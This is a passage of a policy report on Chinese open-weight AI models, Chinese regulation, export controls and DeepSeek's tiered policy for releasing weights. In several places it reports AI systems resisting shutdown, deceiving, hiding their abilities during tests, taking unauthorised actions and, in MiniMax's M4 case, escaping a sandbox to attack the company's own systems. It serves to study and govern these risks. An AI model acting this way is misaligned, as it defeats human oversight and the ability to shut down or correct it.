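American models behave in similar ways. Fortune (2026) described a study in which researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz gave seven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1, a task that would lead to the shutdown of another AI model. All seven acted to preserve the other model, and the researchers reported that their methods included deception and disabling shutdown mechanisms. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker, August 2026) reported on a British evaluation in which agents built on Anthropic and OpenAI models took unauthorised actions online.

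There is therefore little reason to think resistance to shutdown is specific to Chinese models. The remedy does differ, because DeepSeek cannot recall a faulty model once people have downloaded it.

### Concordia's monitoring platform

Individual tests quickly go out of date. Concordia's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform is meant to track the risks over time. Its first report covered the third quarter of 2025 and assessed models from 15 leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, for risks in cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control. Concordia scored each model separately on its dangerous capabilities and on how safely it behaved, then combined the two scores into a risk index for each area.

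In an index of this kind, a model's biological risk can rise either because the model gets better at virology or because it refuses harmful requests less often. Readers therefore need separate scores for ability and refusals to know whether developers are building more dangerous models or protecting them less well.

By May 2026, safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated, according to headlines in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter. This fits the tests of DeepSeek's models, in which later versions had better safeguards but the models would still disable shutdown scripts.

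Concordia launched version 2.0 of the platform at WAIC on July 19, 2026. In August it announced that the risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. This is a serious warning from an organisation that has tracked the same risks for about a year. But the size of the rise depends on how Concordia weights its tests and sets its thresholds, so it does not mean that harm had become several times more likely. The platform has also covered American developers from the start, so the finding is not about Chinese models in particular.

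Concordia's business is AI safety research and advice, so it benefits from rising risk. But it is a Chinese organisation that works with Chinese developers, so it has little to gain from exaggerating the dangers of their models in particular.

### How outsiders grade the companies

The behaviour of a model depends partly on the company that made it. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine AI companies on 37 indicators covering areas such as risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks and information sharing. Z.AI and Alibaba Cloud each received a D-, and DeepSeek an F. Moonshot was not graded. The highest grade was Anthropic's C+.

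The Chinese companies did worst on the practices that matter most before a release. All three received an F for risk assessment and another for "existential safety", where Meta, xAI and the French company Mistral also received an F. Z.AI and Alibaba did better on current harms, with a C-, just below OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's C and well above Meta's D-.

The grades are most useful as evidence of what the companies have shown the public. A low grade does not show that a company's models are dangerous. Mistral finished last, below DeepSeek, although its models are not known for their hacking skills. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, so a company that tests carefully but publishes little would lose marks. The choice of indicators also reflects the aims of the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation whose stated goal is to reduce large-scale risks from powerful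 technologies. By July, the three Chinese companies had shown the public very little about their risk assessment.

### Defenders and documented harm

None of the tests above involved a real victim. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues found no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but V4-Pro, GLM-5.2 and K3 were released later. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 came from OpenAI's models, not Chinese ones.

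This record is somewhat reassuring, because Chinese companies have been publishing strong models since January 2025. If those models made catastrophic attacks easy, someone would probably have carried one out by now. The record is weaker evidence about smaller crimes, because no company can monitor models running on private machines. It also covers only a few months of models as capable as K3.

Open models help defenders too. The Decoder reported that Hugging Face used open-weight models to fend off the July intrusion, and that this took real effort. It did not identify the models as Chinese, so the episode is evidence about open models in general.

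The evidence on DeepSeek's V4 Pro is more direct, but it comes from Fireworks AI, which sells hosted access to the model. Fireworks tested V4 Pro on software vulnerabilities and recommended it to security teams for checking their code. It claimed that the model was more accurate than leading closed models and cost roughly half as much for each vulnerability solved. It also told customers that they would no longer risk running into the "refusal walls" of closed models, presenting as an advantage what AISI's testers recorded as a weak safeguard.

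The price difference is even larger in AISI's own figures. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro $0.28, at the developers' advertised prices. At the lower price, a small hospital or a volunteer software project could afford to check far more code, and an attacker would save just as much when searching that code for a way in.

It is hard to say whether attackers or defenders gain more. Defenders can examine their own systems openly, with full access to the code, and can start before anyone attacks. But they have to repair each flaw and persuade people to install the repair, while an attacker may need only one unrepaired flaw. Well-staffed organisations will probably gain from cheap models on balance. Small, weakly defended networks, the kind K3 could attack in the AISI and CAISI test, are the least likely to have staff who can use the same model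 for protection.

### Present danger or a trend?

The evidence shows that the released models already pose a limited cyberattack risk. Since July 27, anyone with enough computing power has been able to download and run a model that sometimes breaks through a small, poorly defended network on its own and rarely refuses to try. That model could not produce a complete exploit for Chrome, and the tests give no reason to think it could defeat a well-defended bank or power company on its own. A skilled attacker using it as an assistant could achieve more than the model did alone, but the tests did not measure this.

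The models are also becoming more dangerous, and the evidence for this trend is stronger than the evidence for any single result. K3 went further than GLM-5.2, which was only a month old, and AISI found that the gap between open and closed models had narrowed since 2025. The gap could widen again if closed models keep making jumps like those of April 2026. Open models would then be relatively weaker but no safer, because the danger to a company's network depends on what an attacker's model can do, regardless of how capable the best closed model is.

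Biological and chemical risks are harder to judge. The main public evidence on a current Chinese flagship is Concordia's finding that V4 Pro trails the leading models, which does not show how dangerous the stronger open models are. Frontier models are becoming more capable in biology and chemistry, so Chinese models probably are too, but by how much is uncertain.

The evidence does not show that released Chinese models currently pose a danger of loss of control. They sometimes disable a control within their reach, but V4 Pro, at least, showed little of the ability to copy itself or act covertly that it would need to escape human control. DeepSeek's later models have stronger safeguards than its earlier ones, but Concordia found no general progress across the industry on safety against loss of control. Meanwhile, the models are getting better at long tasks, a skill that would also help a model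 working against its operator. If a later release combines that skill with the behaviour seen in the shutdown tests, its developer will have been warned of the risk before publishing the weights.

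## Do China's own rules and standards limit open release?

International texts usually leave the details to national law, so any test that China requires a model to pass before its developer publishes the weights would probably appear in China's domestic documents. These documents differ greatly in legal force. The government can punish a company for breaking a binding rule but not merely for ignoring a standards committee's guidance, although regulators may use that guidance to judge the company's conduct. Frameworks written by research institutes bind a developer only if it adopts them.

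### The 2023 measures on generative AI

China's main binding rules for chatbots are the interim measures on generative AI services. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued them with six other government bodies in July 2023. They apply to anyone who offers the public in mainland China a generative AI service that produces text, images, audio or video, including through an API. Providers must use lawful sources of training data and deal with illegal output. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must also carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the regulator.

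The measures exclude companies and research bodies that develop or use generative AI but do not offer it as a service to the public in mainland China. Weights generate nothing until someone runs them, so on a plain reading a developer that only uploaded weights would fall outside the measures. A company in China that built a public chatbot on those weights would be a provider and would have to comply.

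The large developers also run chatbots in China, so they have to meet the requirements for those services. But these requirements apply to running the service, and a developer could meet them all without testing what its model can do once someone has removed its refusals. Webster described China's rules for hosted AI as unusually well developed, especially on political censorship and monitoring. Censorship and monitoring do little against an attacker abroad who has a private copy of the model.

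Newer rules on AI agents have the same problem. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), the CAC and other departments issued guidelines in May 2026 that require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. A developer can do this for agents on its own service, but not for agents that others build from its released weights.

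Courts could give developers a reason to be careful. In *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, Yablonskaya (2026) described an opinion from the Supreme People's Court on liability for generative AI. Under the opinion, a provider of AI that exists only as software is liable for harm only if it was at fault. According to the official commentary, developers and providers owe a greater duty of care as their systems become more autonomous. A court might therefore find fault with a developer that published a highly autonomous model without testing it, but only after the model had caused harm.

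Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, legal scholars at Tongji University in Shanghai, wrote that China lacks adequate ways to assess the risks of open models or track their spread, according to Concordia AI's summary of their paper. They did not think that open models urgently needed regulation, but warned that a jump in capabilities could quickly change this. They proposed a permanent risk assessment centre for open-source AI and three tiers of risk, based on how capable a model is and how easily it could spread. The top tier would contain highly capable models that would pose a serious threat if used maliciously.

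### From closed-door talks to export controls

By the summer of 2026, the government was considering its own limits. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* reported that officials had been meeting AI companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (Z.AI), since June. The Ministry of Commerce led the talks. The options ranged from simple registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026), which summarises Reuters reporting, added that licensing might cover open-weight models as well as closed ones. Officials also discussed treating the theft or leak of Chinese model technology as an offence under the National Security Law.

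The ministry published a formal proposal on October 16, together with the Ministry of Science and Technology. It would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalogue of technologies whose export is prohibited or restricted. Companies may not export a prohibited technology, and they need a licence to export a restricted one.

Under the proposal, a company exports a model when it transfers restricted technology from China to another country. Xinhua reported that installing a restricted model on servers abroad would count as an export, but that letting foreigners use it through an API, a website or an app would not. Lightweight versions that run on users' own devices would also be outside the controls. The proposal is almost the reverse of the 2023 measures, which regulate services but not the transfer of weights.

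荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article for the magazine Nanfengchuang, listed three thresholds for large models. The core technology of a model would be restricted if the model met any one of them:

- Its training used at least 10²⁶ computing operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- Its capabilities rank among the world's top ten.

China's data laws have two categories of sensitive data, "important" and the more sensitive "core". The government would restrict the export of models trained on important data and prohibit the export of those trained on core data, whatever their size.

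Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's closed model ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion, but 荣 counted it among the top ten.

### What the exemption covers

The ministry's proposed controls would exempt technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers. They would therefore not apply to V4-Pro or the published versions of K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, but they would apply to ERNIE 5.0.

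This exemption would not cover a new model that met one of the thresholds until its developer published it. Putting the model's weights on a website that foreigners can use would transfer restricted technology abroad, so the developer would need a licence. The Ministry of Commerce proposes to make that licence automatic. It said in a published Q&A that companies open-sourcing AI technology would generally be able to export it as soon as they reported it (即报即出).

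The government would thus learn of a release in advance, but would not normally decide whether the model was safe to publish. After publication, the exemption would apply and copies could move freely. The licence would be the government's only opportunity under these rules to stop the weights from spreading, and under the draft it would give up that opportunity in nearly every case.

Until the final catalogue takes effect, a temporary rule already requires companies to register in the ministry's online system before they export any of the listed technologies. 玉渊谭天's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, an October 22 post from a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing. Less than a week had passed since the announcement, which left officials little time to test anything. As ChinaTechNews'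 *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) pointed out, people abroad were already using DeepSeek's models, so registration did not give them access they had lacked. Moonshot published the weights of its high-scoring Kimi K3.1 Pro about two weeks later.

### Do the export controls address misuse?

The ministry gave misuse as a reason for the controls, saying that malicious groups could use some of the listed technologies to attack critical infrastructure. It said China wanted to prevent abuse and keep AI under human control. It also spoke of preventing 技术失控 (technology getting out of control) and the "improper" spread of technology. Here 失控 seems to refer mainly to the wrong people getting a technology, rather than to an AI system escaping human control.

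In the same statement, the ministry said it wanted to encourage open source and promised extra help with technology exports for capacity-building among WAICO's members. China's international texts contain both aims, but this proposal goes further by setting out what should happen when a developer publishes a model, in terms that strongly favour openness.

A model's size, training compute and rank also indicate only roughly how dangerous it is. A 1-trillion-parameter model trained specifically for hacking might meet none of the general thresholds, while a huge model with little skill in dangerous fields would meet one.

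Two of the listed technologies relate more directly to misuse. The government would prohibit the export of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict the export of technology that uses AI to find software vulnerabilities. Most strong general models can do some of both. If officials decided that such a model contained the prohibited technology, its developer could not lawfully publish it for anyone to download. However, the descriptions fit specialised tools better, and the ministry said that most of the listed technologies have specific technical criteria and that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Concordia AI headlined its analysis of the controls "not the end of open weight".

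### Three versions of the national safety framework

China's most detailed official statements on open-model risk come from TC260, a standards committee that works under the CAC's guidance. It has published a version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) explained that the second version was not binding but might preview technical standards and possibly regulations. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argued that the CAC uses these annual updates to keep its influence without passing new binding rules.

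TC260 wrote the *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) to put the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative into effect, according to SESEC's English text. The framework treated open source mainly as a benefit, repeating the Initiative's call to release AI technologies under open-source terms to strengthen supply chains. It warned separately that flaws in a base model pass to the models built on it, and that AI could help non-experts make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. On loss of control, the committee said it could not rule out that a future AI might acquire resources, replicate itself, seek power and compete with humans for control. The framework did not attach a special duty for developers who publish weights to any of these warnings.

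In version 2.0, published in 2025, the committee made "trusted application, preventing loss of control" one of its governing principles. The Straits Times reported that it also added a sudden leap in AI's intelligence to the earlier scenario. Sheehan and Singer also saw growing concern about the abuse of open-source models.

The second version also introduced five levels of risk, from low to "extremely serious". According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the level depends on where people use an AI system, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. A hospital can assess all three for a system it plans to install, but a developer about to publish a model's weights can measure only its intelligence and has to guess where and how widely people will use it. The same weights might end up in a translation app or with a criminal group, so a cautious developer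 would have to grade the model by its worst plausible use, though the framework's grading does not clearly require this.

### What version 3.0 asks of a developer

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is much more direct about open models. In a passage on unreliable safety mechanisms, the committee wrote that people may remove, weaken or bypass an open-source model's safeguards, and that nobody can update or repair every copy (无法实现全局更新修复). It also criticised closed models, whose makers design the safeguards alone and make them hard for outsiders to audit, but did not say which kind is more dangerous.

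The warnings about misuse and loss of control have become more concrete too. TC260 wrote that attackers can now launch complex cyberattacks by giving instructions in ordinary language, and might build and spread autonomous cyberweapons. It cited reports of models that altered their shutdown scripts, hid their abilities during tests or broke out of a test environment into real systems. It warned that such behaviour could make AI harder to control, interrupt and evaluate.

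The matching advice is mild and doesn't cover when a developer should withhold a model's weights. Tse and colleagues, citing version 3.0, reported that TC260 wants model providers and open-source communities to develop shared rules, tell users about a model's risks and the users' own security responsibilities, and specify which uses are forbidden. A developer could do all this in a licence and a page of documentation, both of which an attacker would ignore.

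The CCTV interview in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) described these prohibitions on using downloaded models as "red lines". They limit what users may do with a model, not which models a company may publish. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, acknowledged in the interview that the framework is not mandatory. He called it a yardstick regulators can use to judge a company, and thought following it would earn users' trust.

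Testing is the more promising part. In 央视新闻's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun, of a research institute that helped draft the framework, described a system that combines companies' own assessments, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. If regulators applied this system before a developer published a model's weights, they could identify a dangerous model before its release. But Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical centre of the CAC, said in the same report that regular professional testing of safety guardrails and for backdoors in open-source components was still urgently needed.

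Future standards could make the advice firmer. TC260 set up a working group on AI safety in March 2026 and published its priorities for the year in April. Concordia AI's list of these priorities includes risk grading for AI applications, guardrails and agent safety, but nothing specifically on releasing weights. Zhou Bowen, who chairs the group, also directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute that has written its own framework.

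### Red lines from research institutes

The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published version 2.0 of their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2026. (It is unrelated to TC260's version 2.0.) As Tse and colleagues explained, the framework sets "red lines" (outcomes that developers should never accept) and "yellow lines" (early signs that a model needs stronger protection). The red lines cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control.

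A developer tests its model throughout development and places it in a green, yellow or red zone. It can deploy a green model with standard precautions. A yellow model needs stronger safeguards and special authorisation, and a red one may require the developer to stop deployment or even development. For a yellow model, the developer would normally check users' identities, filter requests and answers, and supervise how customers use the model, all of which depend on hosting it.

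The Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework, which Concordia AI and Z.AI published in November, adapts this procedure for models that people can download. Five of its eight contributors work for Concordia and the other three work for Z.AI. The framework applies only to models with near-frontier capabilities in dangerous fields, so it would not affect most small models.

The procedure begins before training, when the developer should remove hazardous material from the training data and estimate how much more dangerous the model would be without its safeguards. Tse and colleagues cited evidence that removing safeguards increases the danger more in larger models.

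Before release, the developer should attack its own model by fine-tuning it and editing its weights, to find out what a capable adversary could get from it. Outside auditors should have full access to the weights. A model that surpasses the best closed models needs the most intensive evaluation and an independent audit, while one well below them needs only simplified tests. If the developer changes the model's training, the tools available to it or the planned method of release, it should repeat the relevant tests.

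The developer then considers the environments in which people might run the model, who might misuse it, and what it can do without safeguards, and compares these dangers with society's ability to withstand and recover from the harm. If the dangers exceed that ability, the model has crossed the threshold. A published model should cross it at a lower level of capability than a hosted one, because the developer can do less to contain a published model.

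| Zone | Condition | What the developer does with the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is broadly acceptable, even for altered versions | Publishes them in full, with documentation |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with protective measures | Restricts or delays them, for example by giving vetted researchers access first or only hosting the model |
| Red | The model crosses a red line | Suspends or postpones the release and evaluates the model again |

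No other Chinese document considered here links test results to decisions about model weights. The framework omits loss of control from its list of risks but keeps the July red lines, so a developer that followed them would still suspend a model that crossed the loss-of-control line.

The procedure leaves a lot to judgement. The framework recommends weighing all four factors together instead of setting a separate test for each, and accepts that developers will reach different conclusions about the same model. The resilience factor is especially hard to apply, because published weights reach every country at once. A developer might reasonably conclude that large Chinese banks could cope with a new hacking model but that a small country's health service could not. The framework refers to the resilience of "the receiving society" without explaining which society that means when a model is released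 worldwide.

Developers also apply the procedure to themselves, and nobody can penalise a company that ignores it or places its model in the wrong zone. Some companies have begun to use parts of it. The framework includes Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3 as an example, and DeepSeek's December 2026 policy refers to the July framework's red-line categories, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

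### Which document could stop a release?

Only the export catalogue could give the government clear legal grounds to block the publication of weights. Once final, the proposed version would prohibit releasing abroad any model trained on core data, and perhaps any model that officials classed as technology for generating malicious code. Other restricted models could be released under the automatic licence. The government could later require an ordinary licence, which officials could refuse, for the most capable models. The ministry already plans to revise the catalogue as technology develops, so this change would not have to wait for a new AI law.

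Several observers expect tighter limits. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* suggested that China might introduce "tiered governance" (分级管理), with different treatment for different levels of risk. Mark Witzke, a scholar of US–China technology policy, told Shen (2026, *China weighs open-weight AI's security risks against national tech innovation strategy*) that China might come to see models with serious cyber and biological risks as too dangerous to release, especially openly. An article in Lawfare predicted that regulators would act because hacking with very capable Chinese models would embarrass the Communist Party. All three forecasts are plausible, but the October draft, which came after Witzke's and Lawfare's, applies one of the lightest options to open releases.

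The government may not need a written rule to block an open release. Webster had no doubt that it could stop a company from publishing weights "through legal or other means", and inferred that officials had not considered DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. An informal order could work quickly, but developers could not know in advance which test result would prompt one. Under the written rules, a company that registers its model and has not trained it on core data can expect to be allowed to publish the weights, even if its own tests show that the model is dangerous.

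## When will Chinese developers withhold weights?

The government's written rules would allow the release of almost any registered model, so the decision to withhold one falls mainly to its developer. On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of how it will decide, in which it stated for the first time when it will not release a model's weights. The summary deals with "systemic risks", DeepSeek's term for the large-scale dangers of the most capable general-purpose models.

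观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) reported that DeepSeek had removed the document from its website by the next day, after developers began asking whether the company was giving up on open source. The news site relied on copies that social media users had saved, and gave no reason for the removal. DeepSeek may just be revising the text, but until it republishes the policy or explains the removal, nobody outside the company can be sure that the policy is in force.

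### Four risks and two kinds of release

DeepSeek began by restating its commitment to open weights. In *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, 程 (2026) listed the company's reasons, including faster research, outside inspection and local control of data.

The policy covers dangers that arise from "high-impact dual-use capabilities", according to IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* (2026). These are abilities that people can use for good or harm. DeepSeek assesses four areas:

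- Cyberattacks, especially large-scale ones.
- Chemical and biological risks, which include making it easier to design, obtain, spread or use a weapon.
- Harmful manipulation, which means persuading or deceiving large numbers of people, or swaying those who make very important decisions.
- Loss of control, which means that people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model.

DeepSeek's definition of loss of control is much narrower than some uses of the term (失控) in Chinese policy. *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026) reports that the definition includes self-replication, self-improvement, deception, seeking power and resisting changes to the model's goals. DeepSeek tests for loss of control, although Concordia AI and Z.AI had left it off the list of risks in their November framework.

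In each area, DeepSeek assesses what the model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, illustrated the difference between ability and inclination with a model that can deceive people but has no tendency to. That difference matters a great deal for loss of control, where the danger comes partly from the model's own behaviour. A model's reluctance is less reassuring about misuse, because someone who downloads the model can train it to comply.

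DeepSeek requires separate approvals for hosting a model and for publishing its weights, ChinaTechNews reported, because the available safeguards depend on how the company releases the model. A model could therefore be approved for use as a hosted chatbot but not for download.

### Testing without the filters

Before DeepSeek publishes any model's weights, it must test the model in all four areas with its service-level safeguards switched off. Zhao explained that the aim is to test the model roughly as outsiders will receive it. This improves on testing only the hosted version. In Concordia's tests of V4 Pro, for example, the model disabled its shutdown script far more often without DeepSeek's guardrails.

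But switching off the filters leaves the model's own refusal training in place, so this kind of test shows only what happens when an ordinary user downloads and runs the model. In their November framework, Concordia and Z.AI ask developers to also test what an attacker could get by altering the weights.

The policy also covers safeguards inside the model. DeepSeek says it checks the sources of its training data, filters the text and then trains the model to behave safely. Filtering is the most useful of these measures for open weights, but how much it helps depends on what DeepSeek removes.

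Other measures for open models rely mostly on information and legal terms. DeepSeek will publish a model card (a document describing the model) with every general-purpose release, and a technical report where appropriate. The card must name the risks the company assessed, summarise the results, including those of any outside tests, and give reasons for the release. DeepSeek also says its licences and terms of use will cover the four kinds of harm. Its usual MIT licence contains no such limits, so the company would need to change the licence or add separate terms. After release, DeepSeek will watch for public reports of problems and accept complaints.

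### The ethics committee

An AI ethics committee inside DeepSeek oversees the policy. It has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, drawn from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It reviews major changes to the policy, receives risk assessments and reports of serious incidents, and can invite outside experts. DeepSeek needs the committee's approval to publish any model that it places in the upper two of its three risk tiers.

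DeepSeek also requires the teams that test models to be independent of the teams that manage releases, according to ChinaTechNews. This should make it harder for people facing a launch deadline to influence the test results, although both teams still work for the same company.

### Three tiers

For each risk area separately, DeepSeek compares a candidate for release with the strongest downloadable model and with the world's leading closed models available through an API. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) pointed out that a model's overall ranking does not decide its tier. A model that is mediocre at most things but exceptionally good at hacking would still face the strictest conditions.

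| Tier | The model's level in a risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the closed frontier | Analysis against the red lines, strict safeguards, completed tests without service-level safeguards, consideration of a staged release, and the committee's approval |
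| L3 | At or above the closed frontier | Analysis showing a documented safety margin below the red lines, and the committee's approval |

For an L2 model, DeepSeek must give preference to safeguards that still work after release. It must also consider a staged release, but does not have to choose one. For an L3 model, the default is to keep the weights closed unless the analysis shows a sufficient margin.

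The red lines come from the framework that Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published in July. According to 观察者网, DeepSeek uses five of them. It judges how close a model is to a red line by considering where people might use the model, who might pose a threat and what the model would enable them to do.

The safety margin is the distance between a red line and the risk that remains after DeepSeek has applied its safeguards. Engineers similarly set a bridge's weight limit well below the load at which it should fail, in case their calculations are wrong. A large margin matters even more for published weights, because a developer that discovers a mistake after release cannot recall them.

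"Documented" means DeepSeek records the margin internally (经内部记录). The company does not promise to publish the full analysis, and it relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits. Two careful experts could therefore disagree about whether the same test results show a sufficient margin.

DeepSeek will not go ahead with a release if the remaining risk is unacceptable. Its options include pausing the release, switching to another version of the model, or removing the dangerous abilities, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

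### How the tiers move

For example, suppose, using invented numbers, that DeepSeek scores hacking ability from 0 to 100, that the strongest open model scores 60 and that the closed frontier is at 80. A candidate that scores 55 is in L1, one that scores 70 is in L2 and one that scores 85 is in L3.

Suppose DeepSeek completes the extra steps for its model that scored 70 and publishes the weights. The strongest open model now scores 70. If DeepSeek's next candidate scores 68, it falls into L1 and needs only the standard assessment, although it would have fallen into L2 before that release.

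Other companies can move the tiers too. Suppose that a rival publishes a model that scores 78, while an American company raises the closed frontier to 90:

| Candidate's invented score | Open 60, frontier 80 | Open 70, frontier 80 | Open 78, frontier 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | L1 | L1 | L1 |
| 68 | L2 | L1 | L1 |
| 75 | L2 | L2 | L1 |
| 85 | L3 | L3 | L2 |

Each candidate is as capable in the last column as in the first. A model that scores 85 could help an attacker just as much, but DeepSeek would no longer treat it as a frontier model.

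Kimi K3 shows how this could happen. On the simulated company network that the British and American institutes used in July, GLM-5.2 averaged 11 steps and K3 averaged 17, both far fewer than the best closed models. If DeepSeek had applied its policy to those results, a model averaging 14 steps would have been in L2 the day before Moonshot published K3's weights and in L1 the day after. DeepSeek's threshold therefore depends partly on how cautious its competitors are about publishing weights.

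The argument for letting the tiers move is that a model weaker than one already available usually adds little risk. This argument is less convincing when the weaker model is also much easier to run. Few people have the hardware to run K3. A model that was almost as good at hacking but fitted on one GPU would give that ability to far more people, yet a comparison of scores alone would place it in L1.

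DeepSeek does record some factors that the tiers leave out. 程 reported that DeepSeek's risk estimates cover severity, likelihood and uncertainty, as well as a release's marginal and cumulative contributions to risk. But the policy sets no limit on cumulative risk, so it is unclear what DeepSeek would do if that risk became too high.

### The fixed limit

The red lines do not depend on what rivals have published. To continue the example, suppose that a model scoring 95 would cross the red line for cyberattacks and that DeepSeek decides it needs a margin of 10 points. It could publish an 85 but not a 90, however many strong models were already available. (The real red lines describe dangerous outcomes, not scores, so DeepSeek would have to decide how a test result relates to one.)

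But DeepSeek requires the red-line analysis only in L2 and L3. If a reckless rival published a model that scored 98, a DeepSeek model that scored 96 would be past the red line and still in L1. The company's general rule against releases with an unacceptable remaining risk could block its release, but the L1 procedure doesn't require DeepSeek to compare the model with the red line beforehand. Requiring that analysis for every model above a fixed level of ability would close the gap.

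The policy would have changed little for DeepSeek's recent flagship, V4 Pro 0813. Concordia found that its capabilities were less dangerous than those of the best open models and the leading closed ones, which would place it in L1. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*, DeepSeek applies the tiers only to models it has developed but not yet released, so the policy does not cover models that people can already download. The policy will matter more if DeepSeek catches up with K3.1 Pro or the leading closed models.

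### What other developers have held back

Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, and its joint framework with Concordia uses that release as an example for other developers. Staging gives people time to find problems while the company can still fix or withdraw the model. Even a short delay can be useful. In the 11 days between Moonshot's hosted launch of Kimi K3 and the release of its weights, the British and American institutes tested the model and announced the results. But a delay reduces risk only if the developer is willing to withhold the weights when the tests go badly.

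MiniMax instead restricted part of M4, a flagship model with 2.7 trillion parameters that it launched in December 2026. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reported that the company had limited some of M4's capabilities in the public version and would provide them separately to a small number of Chinese research institutions that meet its compliance requirements.

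MiniMax had good reason to be careful. It reports that M4 broke modern cryptographic schemes with no publicly known breaks, and that it found and fixed many serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used open-source software. MiniMax also reports that M4 combined several flaws to escape a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) and attack the company's own systems, which it strengthened as a result. If these results hold up, M4 is a far more serious hacking risk than K3 was in July.

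How well the restriction works depends on whether MiniMax kept the relevant skills out of the public version's training or only trained that version to refuse certain requests. Ma did not say how it was done. Keeping the skills out would be hard, because hacking draws on the same programming ability that MiniMax advertises in M4.

The restriction is also hard to reconcile with China's case for openness. A bank in Nairobi might benefit from a model that finds unknown flaws in its software, but MiniMax is offering the full abilities only to institutions in China. That may be a sensible precaution, and it may also reflect October's draft export controls, which would cover AI technology for finding software vulnerabilities.

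Alibaba and Tencent took a similar approach, announcing that they would reduce the hacking abilities of their advanced models to make open release safer, 观察者网 reported. Moonshot has also reportedly introduced new restrictions to curb misuse, according to Ma. These measures could also hinder defenders, who need models that are good at finding flaws in order to repair them.

A developer's decision to withhold weights does not prove that it was worried about safety. Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max on its own servers in November, and TechNode reported on December 4 that the company had released the weights of a much smaller Qwen4 model. Caution about powerful models and Alibaba's commercial interests would explain this pattern equally well.

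### Earlier promises

Chinese companies had made voluntary commitments on AI safety before. In May 2024 Zhipu, as Z.AI was then called, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul alongside Western companies. The signatories promised to publish the thresholds at which they would consider a model's risks intolerable. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed separate safety commitments through an industry alliance. Chinese companies were catching up quickly at the time. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted in January that DeepSeek and Moonshot had released reasoning models that competed with OpenAI's o1.

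Chinese developers were slower to publish safety policies. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of frontier safety policies in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed 12 developers that had published one, including companies from South Korea and the United Arab Emirates but none from China. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compared eight companies and named frameworks for five Western developers but none for DeepSeek, Z.AI or Alibaba Cloud.

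The companies may have tested their models even though they published no policy. In September 2025, Digitimes relayed a South China Morning Post report that DeepSeek had quietly completed an evaluation of frontier risks. The report relied on unnamed sources and did not give the evaluation's scope or timing. Sarah Sun, who runs the Singapore non-profit AI Governance Exchange, said that OpenAI and Anthropic, unlike Chinese companies, regularly publish risk assessments, partly because doing so helps them raise money. Experts told Digitimes that Chinese companies stay quiet because the authorities are watchful and bad news could damage confidence in the market.

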